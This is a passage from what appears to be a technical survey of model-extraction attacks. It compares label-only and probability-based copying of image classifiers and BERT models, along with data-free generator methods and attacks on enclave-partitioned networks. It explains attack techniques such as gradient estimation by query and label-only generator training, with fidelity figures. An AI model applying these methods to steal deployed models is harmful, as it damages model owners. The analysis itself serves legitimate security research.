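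On Fashion-MNIST, with 10 million queries that returned probabilities, these changes raised the fidelity of one attack from 71.5% to 96.5%. Widening alone raised it to 92.5%, and the estimated starting weights alone raised it to only 78.0%. The original attack was weak because it used synthetic images instead of real ones, so much of the improvement only brought it up to the level of ordinary copies. Still, 96.5% is above the supposed ceiling for that dataset, so the figures of 93.4% and 94.25% are best read as the results of standard training on two particular tasks.

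### Where the disagreements fall

Disagreements are concentrated on difficult inputs. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, measured an image's difficulty by saving the classifier after each of 100 training epochs and recording when its label for the image stopped changing. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the labels of 41% of the test images settled within the first ten epochs, and 99.9% of those labels were correct. The labels of another 7% settled only in the last ten epochs, and 55% of those were correct.

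The researchers then used four copying methods with full probabilities to attack two victims. In every case, fidelity fell as the images became harder, and it was much higher on images the victim classified correctly. Jagielski and colleagues likewise found that copies agreed most easily on the most typical examples of a class.

Published averages are enough to put limits on the size of this difference. Let $c$ be the share of inputs that both networks get right, $s$ the share on which the copy repeats the victim's error with the same wrong label, and $r$ the share on which it corrects the victim. Fidelity is $c+s$ and the copy's accuracy is $c+r$, so

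$$\text{fidelity} - \text{accuracy of the copy} = s - r.$$

The sum $s+r$ cannot exceed the victim's error rate. These two facts confine $s$ to a range. With only two classes, the copy must either repeat or correct each of the victim's errors, so $s+r$ equals the error rate and $s$ can be calculated exactly. The last two columns below show the results of this method for copies trained on soft outputs.

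| Source and task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement where victim is right | Agreement where victim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanton and colleagues, ImageNet | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 91–100% | 42–70% |
| Stanton and colleagues, film reviews | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 92% | 65% |
| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 82–85% | 27–63% |
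| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 60.4% | 64.9% | 67–79% | 19–60% |

None of these copies repeated more than about 70% of the original model's errors. The CIFAR copies are weaker partly because the copier had to use images from other collections.

Agreement on correct answers is also poor evidence of copying, because two good classifiers trained separately will agree there too. Stanton and colleagues tested this by training more copies on a different victim's answers. These often agreed with the first victim nearly as well as its own copies did. A fidelity of 85% can therefore reflect the task both networks learned more than any copying, which matters most for reconnaissance.

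### Fidelity and performance

The ResNet-56 experiment suggested that a more faithful copy could be a worse classifier. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* that this depends on how much data the copier has. They trained pairs of identical networks on varying fractions of the victim's training data. One network in each pair learned from the victim's probabilities and the other from the true labels.

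With 10% of the CIFAR-100 data, the network trained on true labels was 35.4% accurate and the copy 60.8%. With all of the data, the figures were 74.4% and 76.5%. Across datasets and data fractions, the copies that gained most in fidelity over the label-trained networks also tended to gain most in accuracy, although fidelity never reached 100%. Stanton and colleagues had mostly used at least as much data as the victim had, where the gain from copying is small. A copier limited to a few hundred queries has less data than the victim, and in that case better fidelity usually comes with better accuracy.

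Lanzillotta and colleagues also qualify the importance of random initial weights. They compared the internal features of networks trained from different initial weights on small fractions of CIFAR-10. Copies of the same victim resembled one another much more than networks trained on true labels resembled each other. Training on the victim's probabilities had made the copies' features more alike, though their answers still differed on some images. In language models, however, the copies' features were often less like the victim's than those of networks trained in the ordinary way.

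The link between fidelity and performance is weaker in language models too. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, 2025) trained copies with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from larger models and tested them on mathematics, common sense and following instructions. They measured how often the copy and the victim gave the same final answer and how closely the wording of their reasoning matched.

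On all six mathematics tests, copies that agreed more with the victim tended to perform worse. The rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, ranged from −0.09 to −0.63. The authors call the relationship in mathematics statistically insignificant, but in their results the negative correlations on two of the tests, MultiArith and SVAMP, are significant. On the common-sense tests, the correlations were weak and had no consistent sign. Similarity of reasoning did not predict performance any better.

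Size may explain part of the negative correlation. The comparison includes copies of different sizes, and larger copies agreed less with the victim, while larger models generally do better at mathematics. Either way, a high benchmark score does not show that a language-model copy gives the same answers as its victim.

### Many copies fit equally well

Training can produce many different copies that match the victim about equally well, and the copier ends up with one of them. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* examines a set of such copies. The researchers copied each victim with two different attacks, then made variants of each copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its neurons. They made 5,000 variants at each of ten percentages, or 500 if the victim was a language model.

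For the pneumonia classifier, fidelity stayed near 96% throughout, but about 30% of the scans received a conflicting answer from at least one of the 5,000 variants at the lowest share, and more than 70% did at the highest. A BERT language model that classified the tone of financial news showed the same pattern. Its copies kept a fidelity of 92 to 94%, while the proportion of texts with at least one conflicting answer rose from about 14% to as much as 87%.

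These percentages make the disagreement look larger than it is, because they grow with the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of changing its answer on a given scan, at least one would change its answer on 99% of scans. A more useful measure is how often a single variant differed from the original copy. For the pneumonia classifier, no variant differed on more than 4.4% of scans.

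An average fidelity of 96% is still impressive, but the study shows that it doesn't determine which scans make up the other 4%, so an attacker can't rely on one copy to predict the victim's answer on a particular borderline scan. The study probably misses some of the variety that retraining from new random weights would produce, because each set of variants came from a single trained copy.

### How much of a shortfall to blame on labels

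Suppose a label-only copy agrees with the original network on 88% of test images, while a copy trained on full probabilities with the same images, queries and architecture agrees on 93%. Withholding the probabilities then accounts for 5 of the label-only copy's 12 points of disagreement, and the other 7 would remain even with the probabilities. A gap of half a point could be chance, so a careful experiment would train several copies of each kind from different random starts.

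Those 7 points are not fixed across designs, though. Most of the experiments above began with random weights throughout the copy, whereas someone attacking a split network starts with the exact exposed weights. The success of starting at $\lambda = 0.375$ suggests that having those weights should help a great deal, but it is not a direct test. Mixing moves every weight part of the way towards the victim's, while a split exposes some weights exactly and hides the rest.

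When the enclave holds only the head and the exposed layers are kept fixed, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the head's weights, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With exact soft outputs and enough varied inputs, the loss is lowest when the head reproduces the victim's probabilities. The failed search that held back the ResNet-56 copy therefore doesn't occur here.

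The loss on labels is also convex, but many different heads can fit the same labels perfectly, and training may settle on one whose decision boundaries differ from the victim's. A well-trained copy of a shielded head therefore falls short under labels mainly because information is missing. As the enclave holds more nonlinear layers, more of the shortfall could come from training failing to find the best fit, so a comparison with copies trained on soft outputs becomes more necessary to separate the two causes.

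## Labels against probabilities when the copier has real task data

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of withholding probabilities by keeping the copier's inputs fixed and changing only the model's answers. It found that, for copiers who already had some real task data, receiving labels instead of probabilities made almost no difference to task accuracy.

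The researchers attacked two main victims, neither of which had exposed layers. One was a ResNet-34 image network trained on CIFAR-10. The other was BERT-base, a 12-layer language model adapted to MNLI, the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The copier held a random share of the victim's training data. For each share, the researchers trained one copy on the victim's probabilities, one on its labels and one on the true labels, which required no victim. The table gives the accuracy of the copies trained on probabilities.

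| Model | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with 10% of the training data | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| Copy with 50% of the training data | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Victim | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Shafran and colleagues describe the other two kinds of copy as nearly equivalent to these. The copies also learned at about the same speed with 30% or 60% of the data. With 5%, soft outputs helped somewhat.

Soft outputs mattered more when the copier padded a small set of real images with unrelated ones. In each test the copier sent as many queries as the original training set had images, so a copier with 1% of CIFAR-10 sent 500 real images and 49,500 unrelated ones.

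| Real images | Other images | Copy trained on labels | Copy trained on soft outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 1% | House numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 10% | Random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

Noise images are poor queries for a label-only copier. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, cite earlier work in which deep networks put most noise images in a single class. Thousands of identical labels carry almost no information, but the probabilities behind them can still vary from image to image. Once the copier has 5,000 real photographs, it no longer needs the noise, and the gain from using probabilities instead of labels shrinks from 21 points to just over 1.

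### The victim as a labelling service

Shafran and colleagues conclude that a copier with good inputs uses the victim mainly as a labelling oracle, a service that labels data the copier already has. The victim labels a photograph of a horse "horse", as a paid annotator would, and most of what the copy learns comes from the photograph.

In support of this, Krishna and colleagues trained five BERT models on the same question-answering data, changing only the random seed, and compared their answers using F1, a score out of 100 for the overlap in wording. Agreement was 96.9 on the training questions and 90.4 on held-out questions of the same kind, but fell to 53.0 on questions assembled from Wikipedia text and 41.2 on random words. A copier who queries with real task data would therefore get much the same answers from any of the five. This is good for accuracy, but those answers contain little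 that is specific to one victim.

Shafran and colleagues also tested how much copiers depend on task data by altering the victim to return a false but consistent answer whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Copiers with few real images then lost much of the benefit of their unrelated queries, and some ended up with worse copies than if they had sent none. The effect was weaker for some of the MNLI queries, because even nonsense sentences share many words with real ones and the victim answered them confidently.

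The economic half of the argument is less convincing because it compares the cost of 3,000 answers with the cost of 60,000 labels. Shafran and colleagues put the cost of having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at $2,000 to $2,400, or about 4 cents each at the higher price. A copier with 3,000 images could pay the victim's owner up to 80 cents per answer before spending more than $2,400. But the copier's alternative is to have people label the same 3,000 images, which would cost $120 at 4 cents each.

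Commercial models are far cheaper than that. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists recognition services that charge $0.30 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so 3,000 answers would cost $0.90 to $4.50. The paper's attack on a commercial filter for explicit images reached 95.1% fidelity with about 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. Human labels for as many images would cost $72 at 4 cents each. Shafran and colleagues accept that the victim may be the cheapest source of labels for specialist material such as medical scans. The owner of a split device pays no fee per query, so they save money by querying the victim even if it supplies only ordinary labels.

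### What equal accuracy leaves open

Shafran and colleagues measured task accuracy and treated fidelity as out of scope, so the equal curves for copies trained on soft outputs, victim labels and true labels do not show that the copies repeat the victim's mistakes equally often. A copy with 92.09% accuracy could agree with a 95.54%-accurate victim on between 87.6% and 96.6% of images. For the MNLI copy with 81.94% accuracy, the range is 65.6% to 98.3%. The three kinds of copy could fall at quite different points in those ranges.

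The choice of inputs also makes the three kinds of answer look more alike than they would with other inputs. The copier queried the victim with the victim's own training images, and networks like this ResNet usually classify nearly all of their training images correctly. The victim's labels would then be almost the same as the true labels, and its probabilities would be close to one-hot, so the copier would see very few of the victim's mistakes. If the copier instead sent 5,000 new photographs of the same kind, a victim with 95.54% accuracy would mislabel about 223 of them, and those answers would show the copier where the victim goes wrong. The split-half experiment by Stanton and colleagues is consistent with this, since copies agreed with the original more often when they trained on images the original had not seen.

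### BERT copies scored for fidelity

Krishna and colleagues varied the output type and did report fidelity. Their victims were versions of BERT-large, a 24-layer model, adapted to three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), MNLI, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The copier started from the public BERT model and sent each victim as many Wikipedia-text queries as the victim had training examples. The queries were not real task inputs, but the researchers measured accuracy and fidelity on inputs that were.

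The last column below is calculated from their figures as it was for the soft-output copies above. This method gives an exact share for two classes and a range for three.

| Task and output | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Victim's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, soft | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% | 75% |
| SST-2, label | 93.1% | 91.3% | 94.2% | 71% |
| MNLI, soft | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 31–65% |
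| MNLI, label | 85.8% | 77.1% | 80.9% | 27–63% |
| BoolQ, soft | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% | 62% |
| BoolQ, label | 76.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65% |

Withholding probabilities lowered the copy's fidelity by 0.7 points on SST-2 and 1.3 on MNLI, but on BoolQ the label-only copy was slightly more faithful. The copies differed very little in how many of the victim's errors they repeated. On the SST-2 development set, 872 sentences kept out of training, the victim gets about 60 wrong. One copy repeated about 45 of those errors and the other about 43. Differences that small could easily come from the random start of training.

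The number of queries mattered much more. When the copier had soft outputs and made 50 times as many BoolQ queries, fidelity rose from 72.5% to 84.7%, and the copy repeated about 75% of the victim's errors. On MNLI, doubling the queries from half the size of the training set to the full size raised the soft-output copy's accuracy from 75.9% to 77.8%. The label-only copy's accuracy was between these, at 77.1%. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale suggests that a copier with soft outputs would have needed about 77% as many queries to match it.

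Krishna and colleagues conclude that hiding the probabilities is not a workable defence. Their figures support that for these tasks, but a label omits very little when there are only two or three classes. With two classes, the probabilities reduce to a single number, and the label already shows whether that number is above or below one half.

Of the experiments here that compare labels with probabilities, only this one reports fidelity, and it doesn't use real task data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* splits each dataset in a suitable way, with 60% for the victim, 20% for the copier and 20% for the final test, so the copier has real task inputs that the victim has never seen. But its standard attack trains the copy on the probabilities that the victim returns. Training a second set of copies on labels for the copier's 20% would answer the question that Shafran and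 colleagues left open.

### More classes and less suitable images

Getting only labels hurts the copier much more when there are hundreds of classes and the copier's images come from a different source than the victim's training data. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) attacked a network that sorts photographs from the Caltech256 dataset into 256 kinds of object. They queried it with ImageNet photographs, whose categories include 42% of the victim's classes. They then reduced the detail in the victim's answers in several ways and compared each copy with one trained on full probabilities.

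| Answer returned by the victim | Copy's accuracy relative to full probabilities |
|---|---|
| Label only | 76–84% |
| Two highest probabilities | 91% |
| Five highest probabilities | 96% |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 99% |

The second-highest class evidently helps the copier a great deal. An ImageNet photograph may fit none of the 256 classes, which makes the top label close to arbitrary. A second class with its probability gives the copier some idea of which classes the photograph resembles according to the victim model. Orekondy and colleagues conclude that truncation does little to stop copying. That is fair for rounding and for the top five classes, but returning only the top label reduces the copy's accuracy by between a sixth and a quarter, which is substantial.

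Shafran and colleagues later attacked the same Caltech256 victim with the victim model's own training images, and labels did about as well as probabilities. The number of classes was the same in both tests, so the class count alone can't explain the large loss in the earlier one, and the copier's images must matter too.

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) provide a second set of figures by repeating the *Knockoff Nets* attack on five victim models with ImageNet queries.

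| Victim | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Copy, soft output | Copy, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the losses to the number of classes and describe them as low or zero for the last three victims. But the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points, while the traffic-sign copy lost 0.8 with four times as many classes. The number of classes probably contributes to the loss but doesn't predict it by itself. The exact gaps also warrant some caution, because copies trained on soft outputs in the paper's main experiment reached 70.9% on birds and 88.2% on CIFAR-10, well above the figures in this comparison, and the researchers do not explain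 the difference.

*Knockoff Nets* also contains a result that seems to favour soft outputs even with ideal data. When the copier used the victim's own Caltech256 training images, the copy reached 82.6% accuracy against the victim's 78.8%. Orekondy and colleagues credit the regularising effect of soft labels, which discourage the copy from fitting its training images too closely. But on birds, indoor scenes and eye disease, the copies did worse than their victims, by 0.5 to 6.2 points. The comparison also lacks a copy trained on hard labels, so it can't separate the effect of soft outputs from that of training a second network.

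### Why soft outputs help most when data is scarce

The usual statistical explanation is that a soft output is a less noisy training target than a true label. Suppose a dog-or-wolf classifier gives a blurry photograph a 0.55 probability of being a dog, and this probability is correct. The true label, scored as 1 for dog and 0 for wolf, is then random, with the right average of 0.55 but a variance of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. The soft output gives 0.55 directly.

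If the copy can't tell a group of such photographs apart, it must give them all the same label. Suppose the victim's dog probabilities in this group follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An average of soft outputs is then as precise as an average of 25 times as many true labels.

The victim's own labels fall in between. They add no randomness, since the victim always gives the same answer to the same photograph, but they round 0.51 up to 1 and 0.49 down to 0. In this group the victim answers "dog" for 69% of photographs, so "dog" is the most faithful choice for the copy. Suppose the copier chooses "dog" if the average probability of "dog" is above one half or, when they have only labels, if most of the labels are "dog". The table shows how often they would choose "wolf" by chance.

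| Photographs in the group | Soft outputs | Victim's labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 45% |
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 41% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 31% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 16% |

With one photograph, soft outputs have no advantage over the victim's labels, because the copier can only use whether the probability is above or below one half, which the label already shows. With five, soft outputs reduce the chance of a wrong choice by about 4 percentage points. With 101, both methods are almost always right, so the advantage disappears. For moderately large groups, each soft output in this example is worth about 1.5 victim labels. This ratio depends on the mean and spread chosen, but it is of the same order as the 1.3 estimated from the MNLI copies.

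True labels do far worse than the victim's labels in this example, yet they did about as well in the experiments by Shafran and colleagues. The example is deliberately ambiguous, whereas most CIFAR-10 photographs clearly show one thing. When the correct probability is 0.99, the variance of a true label is about 0.01, so using the victim's labels instead removes little noise.

This account also suggests that a copier should need fewer labels when starting from the exposed layers of a split network. The features from those layers already separate the classes fairly well, so the copier has fewer ambiguous groups to resolve than someone who trains a whole network. However, Zhang and colleagues allow their attacker fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-10, which is less than 1% of the training set. Shafran and colleagues' copiers gained most from probabilities in that range, although they had no exposed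 layers to start from.

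## Labels against probabilities when the copier has no task data

A copier with no images for the task can train a second network to generate them. This approach, called data-free extraction, usually takes millions of queries. Withholding probabilities hurts it more than it hurts copying with plentiful real data.

### How a generator replaces a dataset

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) set the pattern for these attacks. Its generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The attack repeats four steps:

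1. The generator produces a batch of images.
2. The copier sends them to the victim and records the answers.
3. Training moves the copy's outputs on those images towards the victim's.
4. Training adjusts the generator so that its next images make the copy and the victim disagree more.

The images only have to expose the copy's remaining errors, so they don't need to be recognizable. As the copy improves on one kind of image, the fourth step shifts the generator to another.

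That step requires a slope. Let $L(x)$ measure the disagreement on image $x$, for example by adding up the differences between the two networks' class probabilities. To increase $L$, the copier must know how it changes with each pixel. They can calculate the copy's part of this slope from its weights, but they don't have the victim's weights. *Data-Free Model Extraction* therefore estimates the slope by taking a tiny step of length $\varepsilon$ in a random direction $u$ and querying the victim again:

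$$\nabla L(x) \approx d\,\frac{L(x+\varepsilon u)-L(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR). The researchers used $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and only one direction per image. These estimates are crude, but a copy of a house-number classifier still reached 95.2% accuracy. The default budget for CIFAR-10 was 20 million queries.

### Why labels hide the slope

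Suppose the step of 0.001 raises the victim's probability for "dog" from 0.5500 to 0.5503. A copier who sees the probabilities measures a slope of 0.0003/0.001, or 0.3, in that direction. The label is "dog" both times, so a copier who sees only labels measures a slope of zero.

If the step crosses a border, the "dog" entry in the one-hot vector drops from 1 to 0, and the measured slope is −1,000. With a step a tenth as long, it would be −10,000. The slope depends on the length of step the copier chose and doesn't measure how steeply the victim's probabilities change.

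Returning only labels is therefore a simple defence against this kind of attack, and it does not reduce the victim's accuracy. An app could undo the defence by explaining its decisions. *MEGEX* (2021) describes an attack on victims whose explanations are based on gradients, the slopes the copier otherwise has to estimate.

### Taking the slope from the copy

Label-only attackers avoided the problem by training the generator without the victim's slope. An early method reached only 50.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4 billion queries. In 2022, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu reached 85.92% on a similar victim with about 8 million queries (*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*).

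They trained the generator using the copy in place of the victim. One part of the training rewards batches that the copy spreads evenly over the classes. Another rewards images that fool a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from a reference collection. The copier can calculate every gradient this training needs.

Balancing the classes raised accuracy by about 6 points. Without balancing, the generator produced very few images of some classes, so the copier learned little about those classes from the labels.

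The reference collection can consist of drawn triangles, rectangles and ellipses. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that using even these images means the setting is not truly data-free. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, removed the need for a reference collection by training two copies from different random starts on the same queries. Their generator looks for images that the two copies label differently. When they do, at least one must differ from the victim, so the image is worth a query. The method could fail if both copies settled on the same wrong answer, though the researchers did not see this happen.

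*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method with eight generators. Before each batch of queries, the generators produce 1,000 candidate images. The attack sends the victim 250 of them, chosen to balance the classes and favour images on which the copies disagree. The copies also retrain on stored answers, which requires no further queries.

### Fidelity with and without probabilities

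The CaBaGE paper reports fidelity for both methods. The victims were ResNet-34 networks with 95.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.52% on CIFAR-100.

| Victim | Method | Queries, soft | Queries, label | Fidelity, soft | Fidelity, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DisGUIDE | 20 million | 8 million | 96.82% | 89.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | CaBaGE | 20 million | 8 million | 97.32% | 90.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | DisGUIDE | 10 million | 10 million | 77.64% | 63.91% |
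| CIFAR-100 | CaBaGE | 10 million | 10 million | 89.56% | 70.54% |

These gaps come from how much the copies learn from each answer and how well they then guide the generator. The missing slope can't explain the gaps, because neither method uses the victim's slope even when probabilities are available.

On CIFAR-10, the soft-output copier had two and a half times as many queries as the label-only copier, but this probably matters little. In the original *DisGUIDE* experiments, copies trained on soft outputs were 94.02% accurate after 20 million queries and 93.36% after 8 million, while label-only copies were 87.93% accurate after 8 million. Giving both copiers 8 million queries therefore reduces the accuracy gap from 6.1 percentage points to 5.4.

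CaBaGE's label-only copier also had to discover how many classes there were, which probably made little difference over millions of queries. The loss functions differed too. When the copier saw probabilities, the copy learned to match the victim's scores, reconstructed from the logarithms of those probabilities. This makes very small probabilities informative, since 0.01 and 0.0001 correspond to scores 4.6 apart. A label-only copier can't use this method, so any benefit from it is part of the disadvantage of seeing only labels.

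The label-only copies also seem to repeat fewer of the victim's mistakes. As before, combining fidelity with accuracy gives a range for the share of those mistakes that each CaBaGE copy repeated.

| Victim | Copy's accuracy, soft | Copy's accuracy, label | Errors repeated, soft | Errors repeated, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.36% | 89.28% | 66–83% | 38–69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.96% | 64.45% | 60–80% | 27–64% |

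The averages suggest a likely difference, but it isn't proven because the ranges overlap slightly. An attacker who wants to study the victim's weaknesses would have reason to prefer probabilities even if task accuracy were equal.

### From 10 classes to 100

CaBaGE's fidelity gap grew from 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 to 19.0 on CIFAR-100. One reason is that the copier has more borders between classes to learn, since 10 classes form 45 pairs and 100 classes form 4,950. The label budget rose only from 8 million to 10 million, so the average number of labels per pair fell from about 178,000 to about 2,000.

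Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 also raises the number of independent probabilities in each output from 9 to 99, while the maximum information in a label only doubles, from 3.3 to 6.6 bits.

Copiers also needed fewer queries to reach a given accuracy with soft outputs than with labels. On CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE reached 88.10% with 3.13 million soft outputs, about the same as with 8 million labels, so each soft output was worth roughly 2.6 labels. On CIFAR-100, CaBaGE reached 69.47% with 2.43 million soft outputs and could not match that with 10 million labels, so each soft output was worth more than four labels. For the MNLI copies, which used Wikipedia text and only three classes, the estimate was 1.3 labels per soft output.

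Using labels instead of soft outputs roughly tripled the CaBaGE copy's disagreement with the victim on both datasets, from 2.7% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.4% to 29.5% on CIFAR-100. For DisGUIDE, disagreement rose 3.3-fold on CIFAR-10 but only 1.6-fold on CIFAR-100. Much of the wider gap in percentage points on CIFAR-100 therefore reflects a harder task, on which even soft-output copies disagree with the victim more often.

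CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 in more than the number of classes. It has a tenth as many training images per class, and its victim model is much less accurate. An experiment would better isolate the effect of the number of classes if it merged the 100 classes into progressively larger groups and kept the images and budget fixed.

### Better images narrow the gap

Sanyal and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 victim model with different reference collections. The photographs came from CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with the victim's.

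| Reference images | Copy's accuracy, label (8 million queries) | Copy's accuracy, soft (20 million) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% | 6.7 points |
| Photographs, 10 unrelated classes | 85.53% | 90.88% | 5.4 points |
| Photographs, 40 unrelated classes | 92.06% | 93.96% | 1.9 points |

Varied photographs of objects outside the task removed most of the gap, even though the label-only copier had fewer queries. They helped even more on CIFAR-100, where replacing shapes with CIFAR-10 photographs raised the label-only copy's accuracy from 43.56% to 72.83%. This 29-point gain is larger than any gap between labels and soft outputs in the CaBaGE comparison.

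Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, found a similar advantage with soft outputs. They chose public photographs whose class names were close in meaning to the victim model's, and reached 94.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 queries. When they reran the original data-free method, it reached 31.18% with 20 million queries.

The size of that difference is questionable because results for the same method range from 31% to 88%. The method's originally reported accuracy was 88.10%, while *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports 59.09% from another rerun with 30 million queries. Comparisons within a single paper are therefore more reliable.

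### Small budgets and diffusion models

Text-to-image models give the copier much better synthetic images. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the copier needs only the names of the victim's classes. The copier prompts Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, with "a photo of a" followed by each name, and trains the copy on 200,000 of the resulting images, using the names as labels. The copier then queries the victim with a small selection of the same images.

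| Victim's task | Classes | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, label | Copy's accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 81.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNette | 10 | 1,000 | 92.3% | 70.0% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 150,000 | 79.9% | 60.5% | 72.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 200,000 | 64.6% | 46.0% | 58.5% |

The CIFAR-10 copy was already 80.6% accurate before the first query, so most of its accuracy came from Stable Diffusion's pictures. Training on 5,000 labels from the victim added about 1 percentage point, while training on 5,000 sets of probabilities added about 8. This is probably because the victim usually classifies a picture generated from the word "dog" as a dog, so the label gives the copier no new information. The probabilities also show how the victim scored the other classes.

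With 200,000 labels, accuracy rose to 87.86%, slightly below the result for 5,000 soft outputs. Extra labels can therefore make up most of the difference here, but this takes 40 times as many queries. Shi and colleagues report accuracy but not fidelity, so their results don't show how many of the victim's mistakes either copy reproduced.

Using realistic pictures did not remove the gap between labels and probabilities at these query budgets, and the number of classes doesn't predict the size of the gap. It was 13.9 points for ImageNette, with 10 classes and 1,000 queries, and 11.8 points for CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and 150,000 queries.

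At very small query budgets, the gap can also nearly disappear because neither copy works. When Shi and colleagues gave DisGUIDE only 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it reached 12.6% with labels and 13.4% with soft outputs. Random guessing would give 10%. The generator had too few answers to learn which images were useful.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, tried to get more information from each label. When the copy classifies an image confidently, the victim often gives the same label, so the query adds little information. Their generator instead produces images close to the copy's decision boundaries and spread along them. When the victim and copy give an image the same label, the copier also trains the copy on flipped and rotated versions with that label, which requires no extra queries.

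With 30,000 labels, their CIFAR-10 copy was 43.86% accurate. They report 39.45% agreement with the victim, measured by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. This corresponds to a fidelity of about 46% if both networks spread their answers evenly over the ten classes. The best earlier method in their comparison used 50,000 labels and reached about 41% by the same conversion, so the lead is modest. Copies made with millions of queries can reach far higher fidelity.

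### Knowing when to stop

A copier without task data has no test images either, so they can't tell whether the copy is getting better or worse. In Nguyen and colleagues' label-only run of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. A copier who stopped at 7.4 million would not have known that about 1.4 million more queries would raise accuracy by more than 20 points.

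Their own method trains the generator to keep some features of its images constant between rounds, so that the copy doesn't have to train on a new kind of image each round. With 10 million labels, the copy reached 85.24% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.82% and 50.21% in their rerun of DisGUIDE.

Those reruns fall below DisGUIDE's published results, possibly because Nguyen and colleagues did not match the victim's input scale to the generator's. They argue that a real attacker would rarely know the victim's scale. But the owner of a split device usually would, because they can read the exposed first layers and the code that prepares images for those layers.

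### What exposed layers would change

All the victim models in these experiments were fully hidden, so the copiers had no exposed weights to use. On a split device, the copier can calculate exact gradients through the exposed layers, and label-only output hides only the shielded part's gradients. If the enclave shields only the head and accepts made-up activations, the copier may not need an image generator, because it can send feature vectors chosen to lie near the copied head's decision boundaries.

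The exposed layers also contain much of what a data-free copier uses millions of queries to learn. The fidelities of 90.98% and 70.54% are therefore black-box baselines for a copier with no data and millions of queries. They are not good estimates of fidelity when the copier already has the network's first layers.

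## Five partitioned image classifiers attacked with labels only

An attacker who owns a device running a split model starts with most of the victim model's trained weights. Zhang and colleagues measured how much that helps by attacking five splitting schemes with labels alone. They compared each result with two limits, a victim model wholly inside the enclave and one wholly exposed. Their main results cover 12 combinations of network and dataset. In *TEESlice*, an extended version of the study, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) average results across 20 combinations, which include two deeper networks.

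### What each scheme shields

DarkneTZ shields only the final classification layer. For ResNet18 with 100 classes, that layer takes 512 features and needs 2 × 512 × 100 = 102,400 arithmetic operations per image. The whole network needs at least two operations for each of its 11 million weights, or 22 million per image, so the enclave performs less than 0.5% of the operations.

DarkneTZ shields the last layers to defend against membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. According to Li and colleagues, the designers' experiments suggested that only the last layers' outputs and gradients revealed membership. The designers tested DarkneTZ against that attack, not against copying.

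The other four schemes divide the network differently.

| Scheme | Inside the enclave | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Serdab | The first four layers | All later layers |
| Magnitude | The 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, and the ReLU steps | The other weights |
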